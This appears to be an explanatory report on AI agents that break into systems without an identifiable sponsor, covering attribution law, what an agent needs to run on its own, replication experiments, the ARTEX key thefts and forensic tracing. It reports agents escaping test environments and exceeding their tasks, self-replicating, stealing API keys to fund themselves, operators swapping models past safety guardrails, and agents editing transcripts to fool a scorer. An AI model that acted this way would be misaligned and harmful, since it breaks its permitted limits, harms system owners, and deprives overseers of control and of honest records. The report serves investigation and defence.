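# Intrusions by AI agents with no identifiable human or state sponsor

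## What an intrusion without a sponsor is, and the rules it meets

An unsponsored intrusion is unauthorised access to a computer system by an AI agent when no person, company or state directed the agent, or when investigators cannot show that one did. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that plans and carries out many steps with tools, without a person directing each one. Agents are easy to set up. Tuquero (2026) explains in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* that someone gives a large language model (the kind of model behind chatbots) access to tools such as web search and a set of instructions. The operator is whoever launches the agent and sets its task. The developer is the organisation that built the model, and may be different from the operator.

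The definition involves both whether anyone directs the agent and whether investigators can show it. A government with a hospital or a ministry offline has only the evidence to go on, and may have to act for weeks without knowing whether the agent runs alone or has a well-hidden sponsor. This matters because both criminal law and the law between states begin by looking for a responsible party.

### Abandonment, escape and self-replication

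An agent can end up running without direction in three ways. The simplest is abandonment, in which the person who launched the agent stops supervising it and it keeps running. To keep running for long, the agent needs permission to continue without approval and computing power that its launcher doesn't have to pay for. At least one real agent had both. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* describes how the security company Symantec ran a honeypot, a decoy system meant to attract attackers, and an agent that connected to it revealed its full instructions. The instructions, labelled "Skynet", allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval and supplied tools for finding leaked access keys and unprotected AI services, so that victims paid for the agent's computing. Symantec described this as "a design meant to sustain itself, with each compromise capable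 of funding the next". Nobody has reported that the agent's makers abandoned it. If they had, it could presumably have continued at least until it used up its steps.

The second route is escape. An escaped agent has left the systems its operator confined it to, the task it was given, or both. In August 2026, Tuquero reports, a man told his AI assistant to book a gym class. The agent booked classes weeks beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list to move the man up. It exceeded its task without leaving the systems it was confined to. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 left both their test environment and their assigned task.

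The third route is self-replication, in which an agent installs working copies of itself, with a model to run them, on other machines. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, compare such an agent to a worm, an older kind of malicious program that copies itself from computer to computer. Unlike an ordinary worm, an AI worm would carry the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or download them from a public site, and then run the model on the machine it had just broken into. Once it has copies on many machines, nobody can switch it off from a central point. Zhou and Freeman, who work at the AI developer Anthropic, have seen models complete the whole cycle only in simplified tests.

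Oliver Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) instead sorts incidents into four types by the barrier the agent passes. Breaking in is unauthorised access to someone else's system, by technical means or by trickery, which human criminals have practised for decades. An agent breaks out when it leaves the environment meant to contain it. The other two types are full escape and infiltration of an organisation from inside. Writing on 9 October 2026, Sourbut says that breaking in and breaking out have happened and calls the other two hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby". The gap between a breakout and a full escape is large in practice, because an agent that has only broken out may still depend on machines that its operator can shut down. Sourbut's types do not include abandonment, because an agent whose launcher has lost interest has not passed any barrier.

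Unsponsored intrusion is related to "loss of control", a common phrase in policy writing, and the two are easily confused. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which a system departs so far from its authorised constraints that the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the outcome. That definition depends on what the operator can do, whereas an intrusion is unsponsored, on its face, when nobody else can find out who the operator is. An agent that obeys its operator perfectly can therefore carry out an unsponsored intrusion, while one beyond its operator's control does not if everyone knows whose it is.

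### Four situations that look alike to the victim

When a victim discovers an AI agent in its network, there are four possible explanations. The agent may have a hidden sponsor, whom nobody has found, or a denying sponsor, whose identity the victim knows but who disclaims involvement. It may have an accidental operator, who admits launching it but never intended the intrusion. Or it may be an undirected agent, which no one directs any longer.

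Sponsors are usually hidden in cybercrime, and agents have not changed that. In November 2026 Google announced what it believed was probably the first fully automated cyberattack. According to Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026), a Ukrainian news item that draws on Politico, the attackers used agents to compare software before and after security updates, work out which flaw each update repaired, and write code to exploit it, all without human intervention. The targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. "Fully automated" here describes the search for flaws and their exploitation, but people still configured the agents. Google disclosed that these people used Russian in their technical documentation, which is a clue to their language but does not identify them.

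"Skynet", which Symantec reported, is another example. Someone equipped it with more than 70 offensive tools, wrote the text that persuaded AI models to treat password theft as routine programming work, and stood to gain from the cryptocurrency it mined on victims' machines. Symantec logged more than 127,000 requests to its decoy from tens of thousands of internet addresses, but did not say how many attackers were behind them. Both cases suggest that the fact that an agent operates independently is poor evidence that it has no sponsor.

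No case from 2026 is a clear example of a sponsor that denies involvement. The closest is a July attack on government systems in Taiwan, which AI Central's *Agents Attack* recounts from research by the Israeli security firm Dream. Up to eight agents at a time, in twelve waves over four days, mapped 21 government systems, took control of 85 user accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The agents also extended the operation on their own to Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. AI Central reports that hackers with links to China were suspected, but it does not report a denial.

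However, instead of denying involvement, a sponsor of this kind can now say that the agent was its own but that it lost control of it. Companies can make a false claim of lost control as readily as states can. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026) reports ethicists' warning that firms may dodge accountability by blaming "rogue" algorithms.

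Several intrusions in 2026 had an accidental operator. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three companies during cybersecurity tests between April and July. Hindustan Times' *Not Skynet — yet* reports that Irregular, an outside evaluation firm, had mistakenly left the models with access to the open internet. The exercises named fictional companies as targets, but real companies happened to have the same names, and the models got into them through weak passwords and unprotected access points. Meta traced a similar breach by one of its own models to a configuration error at the same firm. The Hugging Face intrusion also belongs in this group, since OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own.

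Several experts think that even the word "accidental" understates human responsibility. The computer scientist Vishal Misra told Gulf News in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) that OpenAI's agents did what their training rewarded, in an enclosure whose security was "extremely lax". In the same article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the Hugging Face hack negligence. One commentator objects in Fortune (2026) that the agents in the Anthropic case "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". A scholar of technology law argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *The 'War Games' Problem* (2026) that only humans go rogue, and that a company that does not specify what its software may do should not be surprised when the software tries everything that serves its goal.

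Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is more willing to call agents rogue. He told Tuquero that they may "go rogue" when they take actions that their original instructions did not spell out. The disagreement is partly about vocabulary, but the critics have the stronger argument about responsibility. In each of these cases a company chose the task and could have set tighter limits, so someone is still responsible for the intrusion despite the absence of intent.

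No confirmed case of an undirected agent appears to have come to light by the end of November 2026. On 30 November, Miner (2026), in *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*, sorted the year's headlines about escaped AI into a contained model that used exploits to get out, misconfigured tests, a weakness in how a coding tool trusted its host machine, and a controlled study with a decoy. None of these involves an agent without an operator. A rumoured case arose that month after outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the US aviation regulator. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that the US homeland security secretary said on television that an unnamed contact in the technology industry suspected a superintelligence. The secretary added that he was 98 per cent certain the outages were not cyberattacks. The aviation regulator's trouble came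 from a router installation, JPMorgan's from a software bug and Microsoft's from a shortage of network capacity.

ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* uses a strict standard from a paper by researchers in Singapore and at Berkeley, under which a self-sovereign agent earns revenue, holds the money in a wallet whose keys it possesses, buys its own computing power, and replicates in order to persist. OpenAI's July agents did none of these things. They kept running for six days after Hugging Face locked them out, until OpenAI began to shut the runs down, but somebody else was paying for every machine they used. ITWeb argues that all four components are already on sale, so what remains is a matter of "procurement, not research". That seems premature, because the availability of the parts does not show that anyone has made them work together for long.

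However, the standard requires more than an undirected agent needs, because an agent can steal computing power instead of buying it. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, described to Gulf News an agent that runs on hardware whose owners "just don't know that you're there", so nobody switches it off.

The lack of a confirmed case is also weaker evidence than it looks that none has occurred. Two of the three companies that Anthropic's models breached noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on 16 July, but the public did not know who the operator was until OpenAI, having recognised its own agents, came forward on 21 July. An undirected agent has no operator to come forward, so its victim might well attribute the intrusion to a hidden sponsor and never learn otherwise.

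### The hospital case

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent disables a hospital network. Investigators find copies of the agent on 40 machines in three other states, but they cannot find whoever launched it.

The victim state cannot tell from these facts which situation it is in. A criminal group or an intelligence service may be hiding behind the agent. A company may have lost control of it during a test and either not noticed yet or kept quiet. Whoever launched it may have abandoned it months ago. The agent could have made the 40 copies itself, or a person could have installed them one by one. If a suspect emerges and denies everything, the case becomes one of a denying sponsor. The three states where the machines are located are host states, and nothing so far suggests that any of them knew.

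### Three senses of attribution, and the chain that hangs on one of them

Attributing an intrusion means saying who is responsible for it. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a study by Chinese and European lawyers, distinguishes three kinds of attribution. Technical attribution uses forensic tools to establish where an operation came from, by what methods and over which infrastructure. Public attribution, which Chen and colleagues call political, is a government's open statement of who was behind the operation, and it often rests on intelligence or a geopolitical judgement. Legal attribution treats the conduct as the act of a state under the rules of state responsibility. Technical findings inform the other two, but a government can trace every server used in an intrusion without establishing that any state is legally responsible,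 and it can publicly accuse a rival without meeting any legal standard.

The rules for legal attribution are in the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists, completed in 2001. The Articles have legal force without being a treaty because most of them, including those on attribution, are widely accepted as reflecting customary international law, which binds states through their general practice. Chen and colleagues cite a UN count of 163 cases between 2001 and early 2016 in which international courts and other bodies referred to the Articles. Whether cyber operations have their own attribution rules remains contested.

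Under these rules, an injured state may take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, only against a state responsible for an internationally wrongful act. Such an act must breach an international obligation and be attributable to a state. If an intrusion cannot be attributed to any state, it is therefore not an internationally wrongful act. Chen and colleagues stress that a public accusation cannot by itself justify countermeasures. The lawfulness of self-defence also depends heavily on attribution.

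In the hospital case the chain fails at the first step, even though the damage is grave and any prosecutor would call it a crime. The rules of attribution cover state organs, bodies that exercise governmental authority, and people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, so each rule requires a person or an organisation. Chen and colleagues note that AI may obscure the human agency that state responsibility has traditionally required. That describes an intrusion with a hidden sponsor, whose role better evidence could reveal. If the agent is undirected, there is no human agency for better forensics to find.

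Domestic law depends just as much on a responsible party. After OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face intrusion, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and he and 14 colleagues asked it to preserve its records. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would oblige AI companies to maintain a single point from which to shut their systems down, which presupposes that a company still controls the system. According to ITWeb, the answer under existing law is always to find whoever deployed the agent, and no regulation in force addresses an agent that funds and copies itself. Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon argue more broadly, as IAPS's *In Foreign Affairs* summarises, that nobody designed the existing legal and policy frameworks with autonomous cyber-agents in mind. That looks overstated for accidental operators, given how quickly the subpoena followed, but it applies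 much more strongly to the hospital case, where there is nobody to subpoena.

Two doctrines of international law depend less on who sent the intruder. Due diligence requires each host state to take reasonable steps to stop others from using its territory to harm another state, though governments dispute whether this duty is binding in cyberspace. Necessity can excuse an otherwise unlawful act when that act is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril, and a state may plead necessity even if no other state has done wrong.

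## Judging whether an agent could be operating on its own

In the hospital case, investigators have copies of an agent from 40 machines and know nothing about who launched it. Before a government treats such an agent as undirected, it should ask whether the agent could have kept running without anybody's help. If not, someone is still paying for it, hosting it or restarting it, and it is worth continuing to look for them. Even an agent that could have run without help may have a hidden sponsor.

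### What an agent needs in order to last

Policy researchers use the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" for a system that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months with no human oversight. By their definition, it must be able to do roughly what ten experienced hackers could do in several months with a budget of up to a million dollars. Besides being good at hacking, such an agent needs five tactics to keep itself running: setting up and maintaining machines, coordinating its copies, acquiring computing power and money, evading detection and shutdown, and adapting as conditions change. A human operator can do some of this work, for example by renting servers in advance or restarting the agent after a takedown. An agent operating on its own has to manage without that help, even if its hacking is mediocre and its victims are poorly defended.

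The machines matter mainly because the agent's model has to run somewhere. An agent can run its own copy of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, or send requests over the internet to a company's model using an API key, a string of characters that identifies the account to charge. Running a copy takes GPUs, the processors on which most AI models run. A model good enough for the campaigns described above might need tens to hundreds of Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPUs, though weaker agents need far fewer. The weights of a large open model also take up hundreds of gigabytes, around a hundred thousand times the size of WannaCry, the ransomware worm of 2017. Moving that much data and keeping GPUs busy leaves traces. If the 40 machines in the hospital case are ordinary office servers, the agent's model is probably running elsewhere, on someone's hardware or through someone's account.

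Agents have had trouble renting cloud machines legitimately. In RepliBench, a set of replication tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, agents could set up machines through a cloud provider's interface but could not pass the identity checks that providers run on customers. The tested models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Stealing access avoids the checks altogether. In an intrusion analysed by the security company Sysdig, attackers found login details in publicly readable cloud storage, widened their access, and then used the victim's account to query AI models and start GPU machines. That one account provided most of what an agent would need. Stolen access can also last for weeks. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* recounts an example from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities,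 in which an attacker got an exposed agent to reveal its API key and used the key for about three weeks, consuming model credits that METR valued at about $600,000.

Coordination is the easiest of an agent's needs to do without. Conventional malware often receives commands from a central server, which investigators can find and seize. Copies of an agent could instead message each other and vote on targets, though this is still mostly hypothetical for agents spread across victims' machines. Each copy could also work alone, but the copies would then waste effort on the same targets, and one careless copy could alert a network's defenders to the rest.

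Real attacks provide some evidence about survival and adaptation, but only over short periods. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) describes an intrusion into a decoy that Amazon's cloud business had set up to look like a server offering tools to AI systems. Within 348 milliseconds the intruder picked out the tool that supplied (fake) cloud credentials, then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. It scheduled tasks to keep itself installed, asked for a key to Amazon's model service, and tried five ways of sending data out, changing its method after each failure. Amazon judged with moderate confidence that the intruder was an autonomous agent.

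In a case Microsoft disclosed in November, an agent's requests to a store of secrets failed because they used the wrong version of the interface. The agent corrected them about 28 seconds later without human help, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026). Google saw an attacker's agents do something similar on a larger scale. Biometric Update reports that the agents fixed technical problems as they arose and changed their internet addresses without anyone stepping in. Repairing a failed request is much easier than outlasting a defender who is trying to remove the agent, and nobody has reported an agent that combined all five tactics for months.

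### When the pieces might come together

Two measured trends allow a rough estimate of when an agent could do all of this at the level of a criminal gang. Both use the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that an AI model completes half the time. The calculation needs a target, and one choice is a month of working time, or about 192 hours. The wait is then

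months to go = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon).

For software engineering tasks, METR estimated that GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, had a horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes, and that horizons double about every seven months. That leaves 4.9 doublings, which would take 34 months, until late 2028. For cyber tasks, the UK AI Security Institute measured a horizon of 1 hour 20 minutes in about mid-2025, doubling every eight months. That leaves 7.2 doublings, which would take until spring 2030. The estimate as of March 2026 was therefore 2028 to 2030.

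The estimate assumes that both trends continue and that the test tasks resemble the work of a real campaign. Neither set of tasks covers some of that work well, such as staying hidden for months. The date would depend on whichever necessary skill develops last. A month may also be too short a target, and a target of six months would add 2.6 doublings and move the range to between 2030 and early 2032.

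The software date depends on how reliable the agent must be. Some steps in an intrusion allow only one try, because a failure alerts the defender. GPT-5.2's horizon falls to 55 minutes if it has to succeed 80 per cent of the time, and starting from that figure moves the date from late 2028 to mid-2030. The date could also be earlier, because an attacker who can retry easily and unnoticed needs only an occasional success.

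Later measurements suggest an earlier date. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) found that METR's stricter 80 per cent horizon had been doubling about every 4.2 months. At that pace, the horizon would grow from 16 hours to 192 hours by around the middle of 2027. If the horizon for cyber tasks grew at the same pace from its 2025 starting point, it would reach 192 hours around the end of 2027.

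These dates are less certain than the arithmetic makes them look, because METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything above 16 hours. But a doubling time of seven or eight months now looks too long, and 2028 is no longer a cautious planning date. The hospital's government also shouldn't treat any of these dates as the earliest that an undirected agent could be possible, because they describe an agent that can beat well-defended networks, and many hospitals aren't well defended.

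### Self-replication in tests

Replication helps meet several of the needs at once, because an agent that can install itself on a stolen machine gains hardware, a model and a spare copy. In the UK AI Security Institute's replication evaluations, run in controlled settings, success rates rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. RepliBench breaks replication into skills, such as obtaining resources and persisting on a machine, and scores each one separately, so a model can do well on most of them without ever having completed a full replication.

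In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade Research gave an agent a single prompt and did not intervene after that. The prompt told the agent to break into a second machine on an isolated network, take the login details it found there, and install a working copy of a model together with the harness, the program that lets a model act. The team counted a run as a success if the copy on the second machine answered requests.

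| Model running the agent | Model it copied | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 29 (81%) |
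| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 12 (33%) |

The Qwen models are open-weight and come from the Chinese company Alibaba. Claude and GPT are commercial models whose developers keep the weights private, so they could not copy themselves and installed Qwen instead. The 81 per cent figure for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well a strong model can spread a weaker one. An agent that did this outside a laboratory would leave behind copies of a model less capable than itself.

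The percentages also exclude refusals, which were common for some models. Qwen3.5-122B refused the task in 77 of 124 runs. Counting those refusals, it produced a working copy in about 7 per cent of attempts. Excluding refusals makes sense when measuring what a model can do, but a government assessing a particular agent must also consider whether the agent's model would agree to carry out the task.

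Copying the model proved harder than hacking the target. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64 per cent of its runs, but located the model files it was supposed to copy in only 26 per cent. Some agents, without any prompting, downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of transferring them. Air and colleagues saw this most often with Claude Opus 4.6.

The copies could also attack other machines. When the team started new runs from machines that an agent had already taken over, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 9 per cent of the time at the second step and 6 per cent at the third. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented machine in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with one prompt at the start. The last copy was working and able to continue when the team stopped the experiment.

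An agent with a success rate of 6 per cent can still spread if it makes enough attempts. If a copy succeeds with probability *p* on each machine it tries, the number of copies grows once each copy tries more than 1/*p* machines before someone removes it. At 6 per cent, that is about 17 machines. This assumes the agent can find that many machines that are equally easy to enter and able to run its model.

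Real networks rarely match the conditions in the experiments, where each target had one easily exploited weakness and no defensive layers. The team also supplied machines with suitable GPUs and put each agent's next target at a fixed address. An agent loose on the internet would have to find suitable machines itself and move tens or hundreds of gigabytes to them without setting off an alarm.

This is less reassuring if the agent can choose its targets. An agent that has to break into a particular bank will face defences that the experiments left out, but one that only needs somewhere to run can skip any machine it can't easily compromise. Human attackers who use AI already do this. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a financially motivated attacker who relied on AI tools abandoned hardened networks for softer ones. According to Amazon, the attacker compromised more than 600 firewall devices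 in over 55 countries. For now, a replicating agent is therefore probably limited more by the availability of suitable GPUs than by good defences.

The experiments also did not test whether an agent would replicate unprompted, since the prompt told it to. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Zhang and others in which over half of the tested models tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of machines. That is some evidence of an inclination to replicate, though again in a setting that researchers had built.

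### The ARTEX key thefts

The closest thing to a self-supporting operation outside a laboratory is a case Amazon reported on 13 November 2026, in which AI agents had been stealing the means to pay for the AI models they ran on. The agents used ARTEX, an open-source program for penetration testing, in which security staff try to break into systems with the owner's permission. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026), a user called "Autumn-27" released it in July 2026 and took the original down in October because attackers were abusing it, but others had already made copies. An operator types an objective into a web console, and several agents divide up the work. ARTEX has no model of its own, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). It connects to outside providers, so somebody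 has to pay for every step the agents take.

In the largest campaign, the victims paid for the AI models that the agents ran on. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* gives the fullest account. The agents searched the internet for exposed AI applications, extracted the API keys stored in them, checked that the keys worked, and added them to a shared pool. They then used these keys to make the model requests that drove the next round of searching. Amazon called this a "self-sustaining operation". The agents' records named hundreds of targets, including tools for building AI applications and gateways that connect companies to several AI models.

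Amazon learned all this from requests the agents sent to MadPot, its worldwide network of decoys. Some of the decoys posed as services that give access to AI models. The agents' requests to them contained the agents' operating memory, presumably because the agents mistook the decoys for models they could use. An agent has to send its model whatever context the next step requires, so whoever runs the model, or pretends to, can read that context.

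The campaign may have lasted longer than the month usually reported. Moses, writing on Amazon's security blog, gives 3 October to 5 November as the period in which the decoys captured the requests. Cybernews treats these as the dates the campaign began and was disrupted, but it could have begun earlier or continued afterwards without reaching a decoy.

It is also unclear how much the agents stole. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks, Hospitals* (2026) reports that Amazon could not verify what they claimed to have achieved on systems outside its own sensors. The security company Check Point examined ten ARTEX installations whose operators had left their databases open, and IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that the agents sometimes mistook a successful reply from a server for a successful theft of cryptocurrency.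 An agent's memory can therefore be wrong about what it did, and investigators should check it against the victims' logs.

People were plainly in charge of the key thefts. Operators told the agents to work through a fixed sequence of countries, to favour companies' live sites over personal projects, and to grade each stolen credential by whether it worked and what it could reach. Sample instructions ruled out targets in mainland China and government domains, and required all outgoing traffic to pass through proxies, intermediate machines that hide where it comes from. Amazon linked the activity with moderate confidence to several separate groups connected to China, citing among other things the simplified Chinese in the prompts and the time-zone settings. (IBTimes UK attaches the "moderate confidence" to the use of ARTEX instead, but the evidence that Cybernews lists concerns the link to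 China.)

The agents met one need, access to a model, for about a month at other people's expense. None of the accounts describes them obtaining the proxies or the machines that ran ARTEX, so someone presumably supplied both. Another campaign in the same records used live deepfakes to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. Agents in RepliBench failed similar checks, but if agents learn to pass them reliably, they could open their own accounts.

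Check Point's databases also show that human involvement may be hard to see from outside. In one cryptocurrency campaign, operators set 292 objectives, and the agents then produced 400,791 messages with no further prompting. During that time, the campaign would have looked the same if its operators had walked away. It earned nothing, so an agent that had to pay for its computing from the proceeds would soon have stopped. Stolen keys are therefore a more plausible way for an abandoned agent to keep running.

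On one installation, the operator stepped in when Anthropic's Opus 5.5 triggered its safety guardrails, and switched to more permissive Chinese models. In a controlled test that Help Net Security describes, an agent running on ARTEX found eight of nine planted credentials, but its model then declined to use them. An agent without an operator would have to detect such a refusal and change models by itself, and no account of ARTEX reports an agent doing that.

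### A checklist for investigators

For each need, investigators can look for evidence that the agent met it without a person, and for evidence that someone else did.

| Need | Suggests the agent manages alone | Suggests a person is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Logs trace every new installation to an earlier copy | Someone rented the servers and keeps renewing them |
| A model | The copies run local weights, or the agent replaces lost model access itself | A willing customer pays for the model, or someone changes it after a refusal |
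| Money or stolen access | Keys or funds that the agent stole pay for its later activity | Proceeds leave for accounts that the agent never draws on |
| Coordination | Copies agree on new targets among themselves, or each works alone | New targets or exclusions arrive from outside |
| Surviving removal | Remaining copies restore the deleted ones | Replacements come from a server that no copy controls |
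| Adaptation | The agent overcomes unfamiliar obstacles over weeks | Updated software arrives that no copy wrote |

An agent has to meet all of these needs, except perhaps coordination, to last on its own, so one entry in the middle column proves little. The ARTEX agents' stolen access would be one such entry, but their operators' choice of countries and exclusions would count against the agents operating on their own.

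The age of the human traces matters as much as their existence. A list of forbidden targets in an agent's memory shows that someone once set limits, but an abandoned agent would still carry that list. Investigators should look for the most recent sign of a person. Silence since then is weak evidence of abandonment, given how long Check Point's operators left their agents alone. A better test is what happened when the agent hit a problem that normally requires an operator's help, such as a revoked key, a model's refusal or an expired server lease. If the agent got past several of these with no outside contact, that is fairly strong evidence that it runs alone. If it stopped at the first and resumed a day later with a new key from an unknown source, somebody probably supplied the key.

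Dependence on a commercial model provider doesn't prove that an agent has a sponsor, because the account may belong to a victim whose key the agent stole. It does mean that the provider can refuse to serve the agent. An agent with a single key stops working when the provider cancels that key, unless it can find another or fall back on a model of its own. The ARTEX pool weakened this control, since each cancelled key left the others in use. An agent that runs open weights on a captured machine is not subject to it, and Air and colleagues found that their copies had no external dependencies once the transfer was complete.

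The hospital therefore needs to establish first where the model is running. If the 40 copies send their requests to a commercial provider, that company may hold a record of the agent's instructions and can cut off its access within minutes of identifying the account. If each copy runs its own weights, investigators have no provider to contact and will have to work from the machines themselves.

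## Tracing the agent to the people and companies behind it

The hospital's investigators can start from where the model runs. They first decide whether the intruder is an agent, and preserve its records before anyone cleans up. Then they trace its access to models, machines, money and credentials, question the companies this leads them to, and state how confident they are in the result. Most of this is ordinary forensic practice, but when the intruder is an agent, the records that would identify the operator may belong to a company that doesn't know it has them.

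### Agent, script or person

To identify an AI agent, investigators look for behaviour that is improvised, unlike a script's prewritten steps, and too fast for a human. Amazon reasoned this way about the decoy intrusion it described on 3 December 2026. The decoy's tools had no public documentation. According to Clubic, Amazon argued that a person would have needed hours to understand them and would probably have made a typing error in 94 actions. Amazon had only moderate confidence in its conclusion.

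That caution seems right. Ninety-four actions in 12.7 minutes is about one every eight seconds, which a practised hacker with prepared commands might manage. The intruder picked out the tool with the credentials in 348 milliseconds, too fast for a person to have read the list of tools, but a script that searched the list for words like "credentials" could have done it. The way the intruder changed its method after each failure is better evidence of an agent. None of this shows whether somebody launched the agent that day or was watching it work.

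For now, agents are fairly easy to recognise. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which agents used standard hacking tools but left distinct operational traces. Google's analysts think today's attack frameworks give up stealth for speed, and expect both stealth and sophistication to improve.

### Preserving the records, including the intruder's own

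An agent can produce more evidence than people can read. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events from the July intrusion, which the company analysed with its own AI agents in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. A hospital is unlikely to have such a model ready, so a government that expects to help hospitals after an intrusion should prepare one in advance.

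Investigators also need the intruder's own files, because traces of people tend to turn up there. Google's evidence about exploit_agent, the system behind the automated attack it announced in November, came from an exposed staging server, a machine where attackers keep tools and stolen data. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the attribution to Russian speakers rests on comments in the code. One configuration file contained an instruction to enter API keys there and not in a chat. That instruction would make sense if a chatbot had written the file for a Russian-speaking customer, and in any case it was meant for someone to read. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, a comment on the keys also described the system as a "pilot", which suggests that people were still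 trying it out. Google named no group or state. Comments in Russian are easy to plant, so on their own they are weak evidence even of the users' language.

Operation Snowball left a fuller record. Malbear Labs, which published its research on 8 November, found the attacker's unprotected working directory during a routine search for exposed folders. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the directory held more than 70 session transcripts of an agent that had spent over two weeks attacking a European telecommunications provider and 13 organisations hosted on its infrastructure. The operator wrote in Chinese, sometimes no more than "Go on" or "Stop". In other messages, the operator set a range of addresses to attack, put three internal machines off limits, and followed up on the agent's list of vulnerabilities. The agent handled obstacles itself, and when security software blocked its network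 tunnelling tool, it wrote a replacement. Malbear considered the evidence consistent with an operator of Chinese origin but did not link the operator to a state.

The messages from Snowball's operator would not have been in the victims' logs, and the Russian comments were on the attackers' server. Both discoveries depended on attackers leaving a machine open. An investigator with only the hospital's logs could easily miss an operator of this kind.

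The intruder's records can also be false. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined about 1,300 transcripts of OpenAI's agents for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts to see whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way. So they researched how to edit or delete the transcripts, and worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run, although nobody had asked them to hide anything from investigators. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained such substitutions, all on a small scale.

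An intruder may also destroy evidence of other intruders. The exploit_agent server held a script that removed rival attackers' webshells (small programs that give remote control of a web server). If two intruders have been in a hospital's network, the surviving evidence may come mostly from the one that removed the other's files.

### Following access, hosting, payment and credentials

The quickest way to identify who is behind an agent is usually to trace its access to a model, because every request to a commercial model is billed to someone. If the access was stolen, the bill leads to the victim instead of the intruder. Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, handled several cases in 2026 in which intruders ran models at a victim's expense. Help Net Security reports that the charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some cases and reached $1 million in the worst.

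Thieves also resell this access. Google calls the underground shops that offer it "LLM Mixers". They charge between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, the word fragments that providers use to calculate prices. An investigator who traces an agent's requests to an account may therefore find a company whose access was stolen, and then have to go through a reseller to identify the customer who ran the agent. The reseller may have the only record of the customer's payment, and has little reason to hand it over.

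Tracing the hosting can also lead investigators to other victims. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes how the company's agents took over someone else's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and attacked Hugging Face from there. They stored tools and stolen credentials in another person's account on a service that the report calls Organization 1. The captured machines fetched new instructions every five seconds from a public dataset on Hugging Face, so the command channel also ran through the victim's own platform. Investigators who looked up who was paying for these machines and accounts would have found people with no part in the attack.

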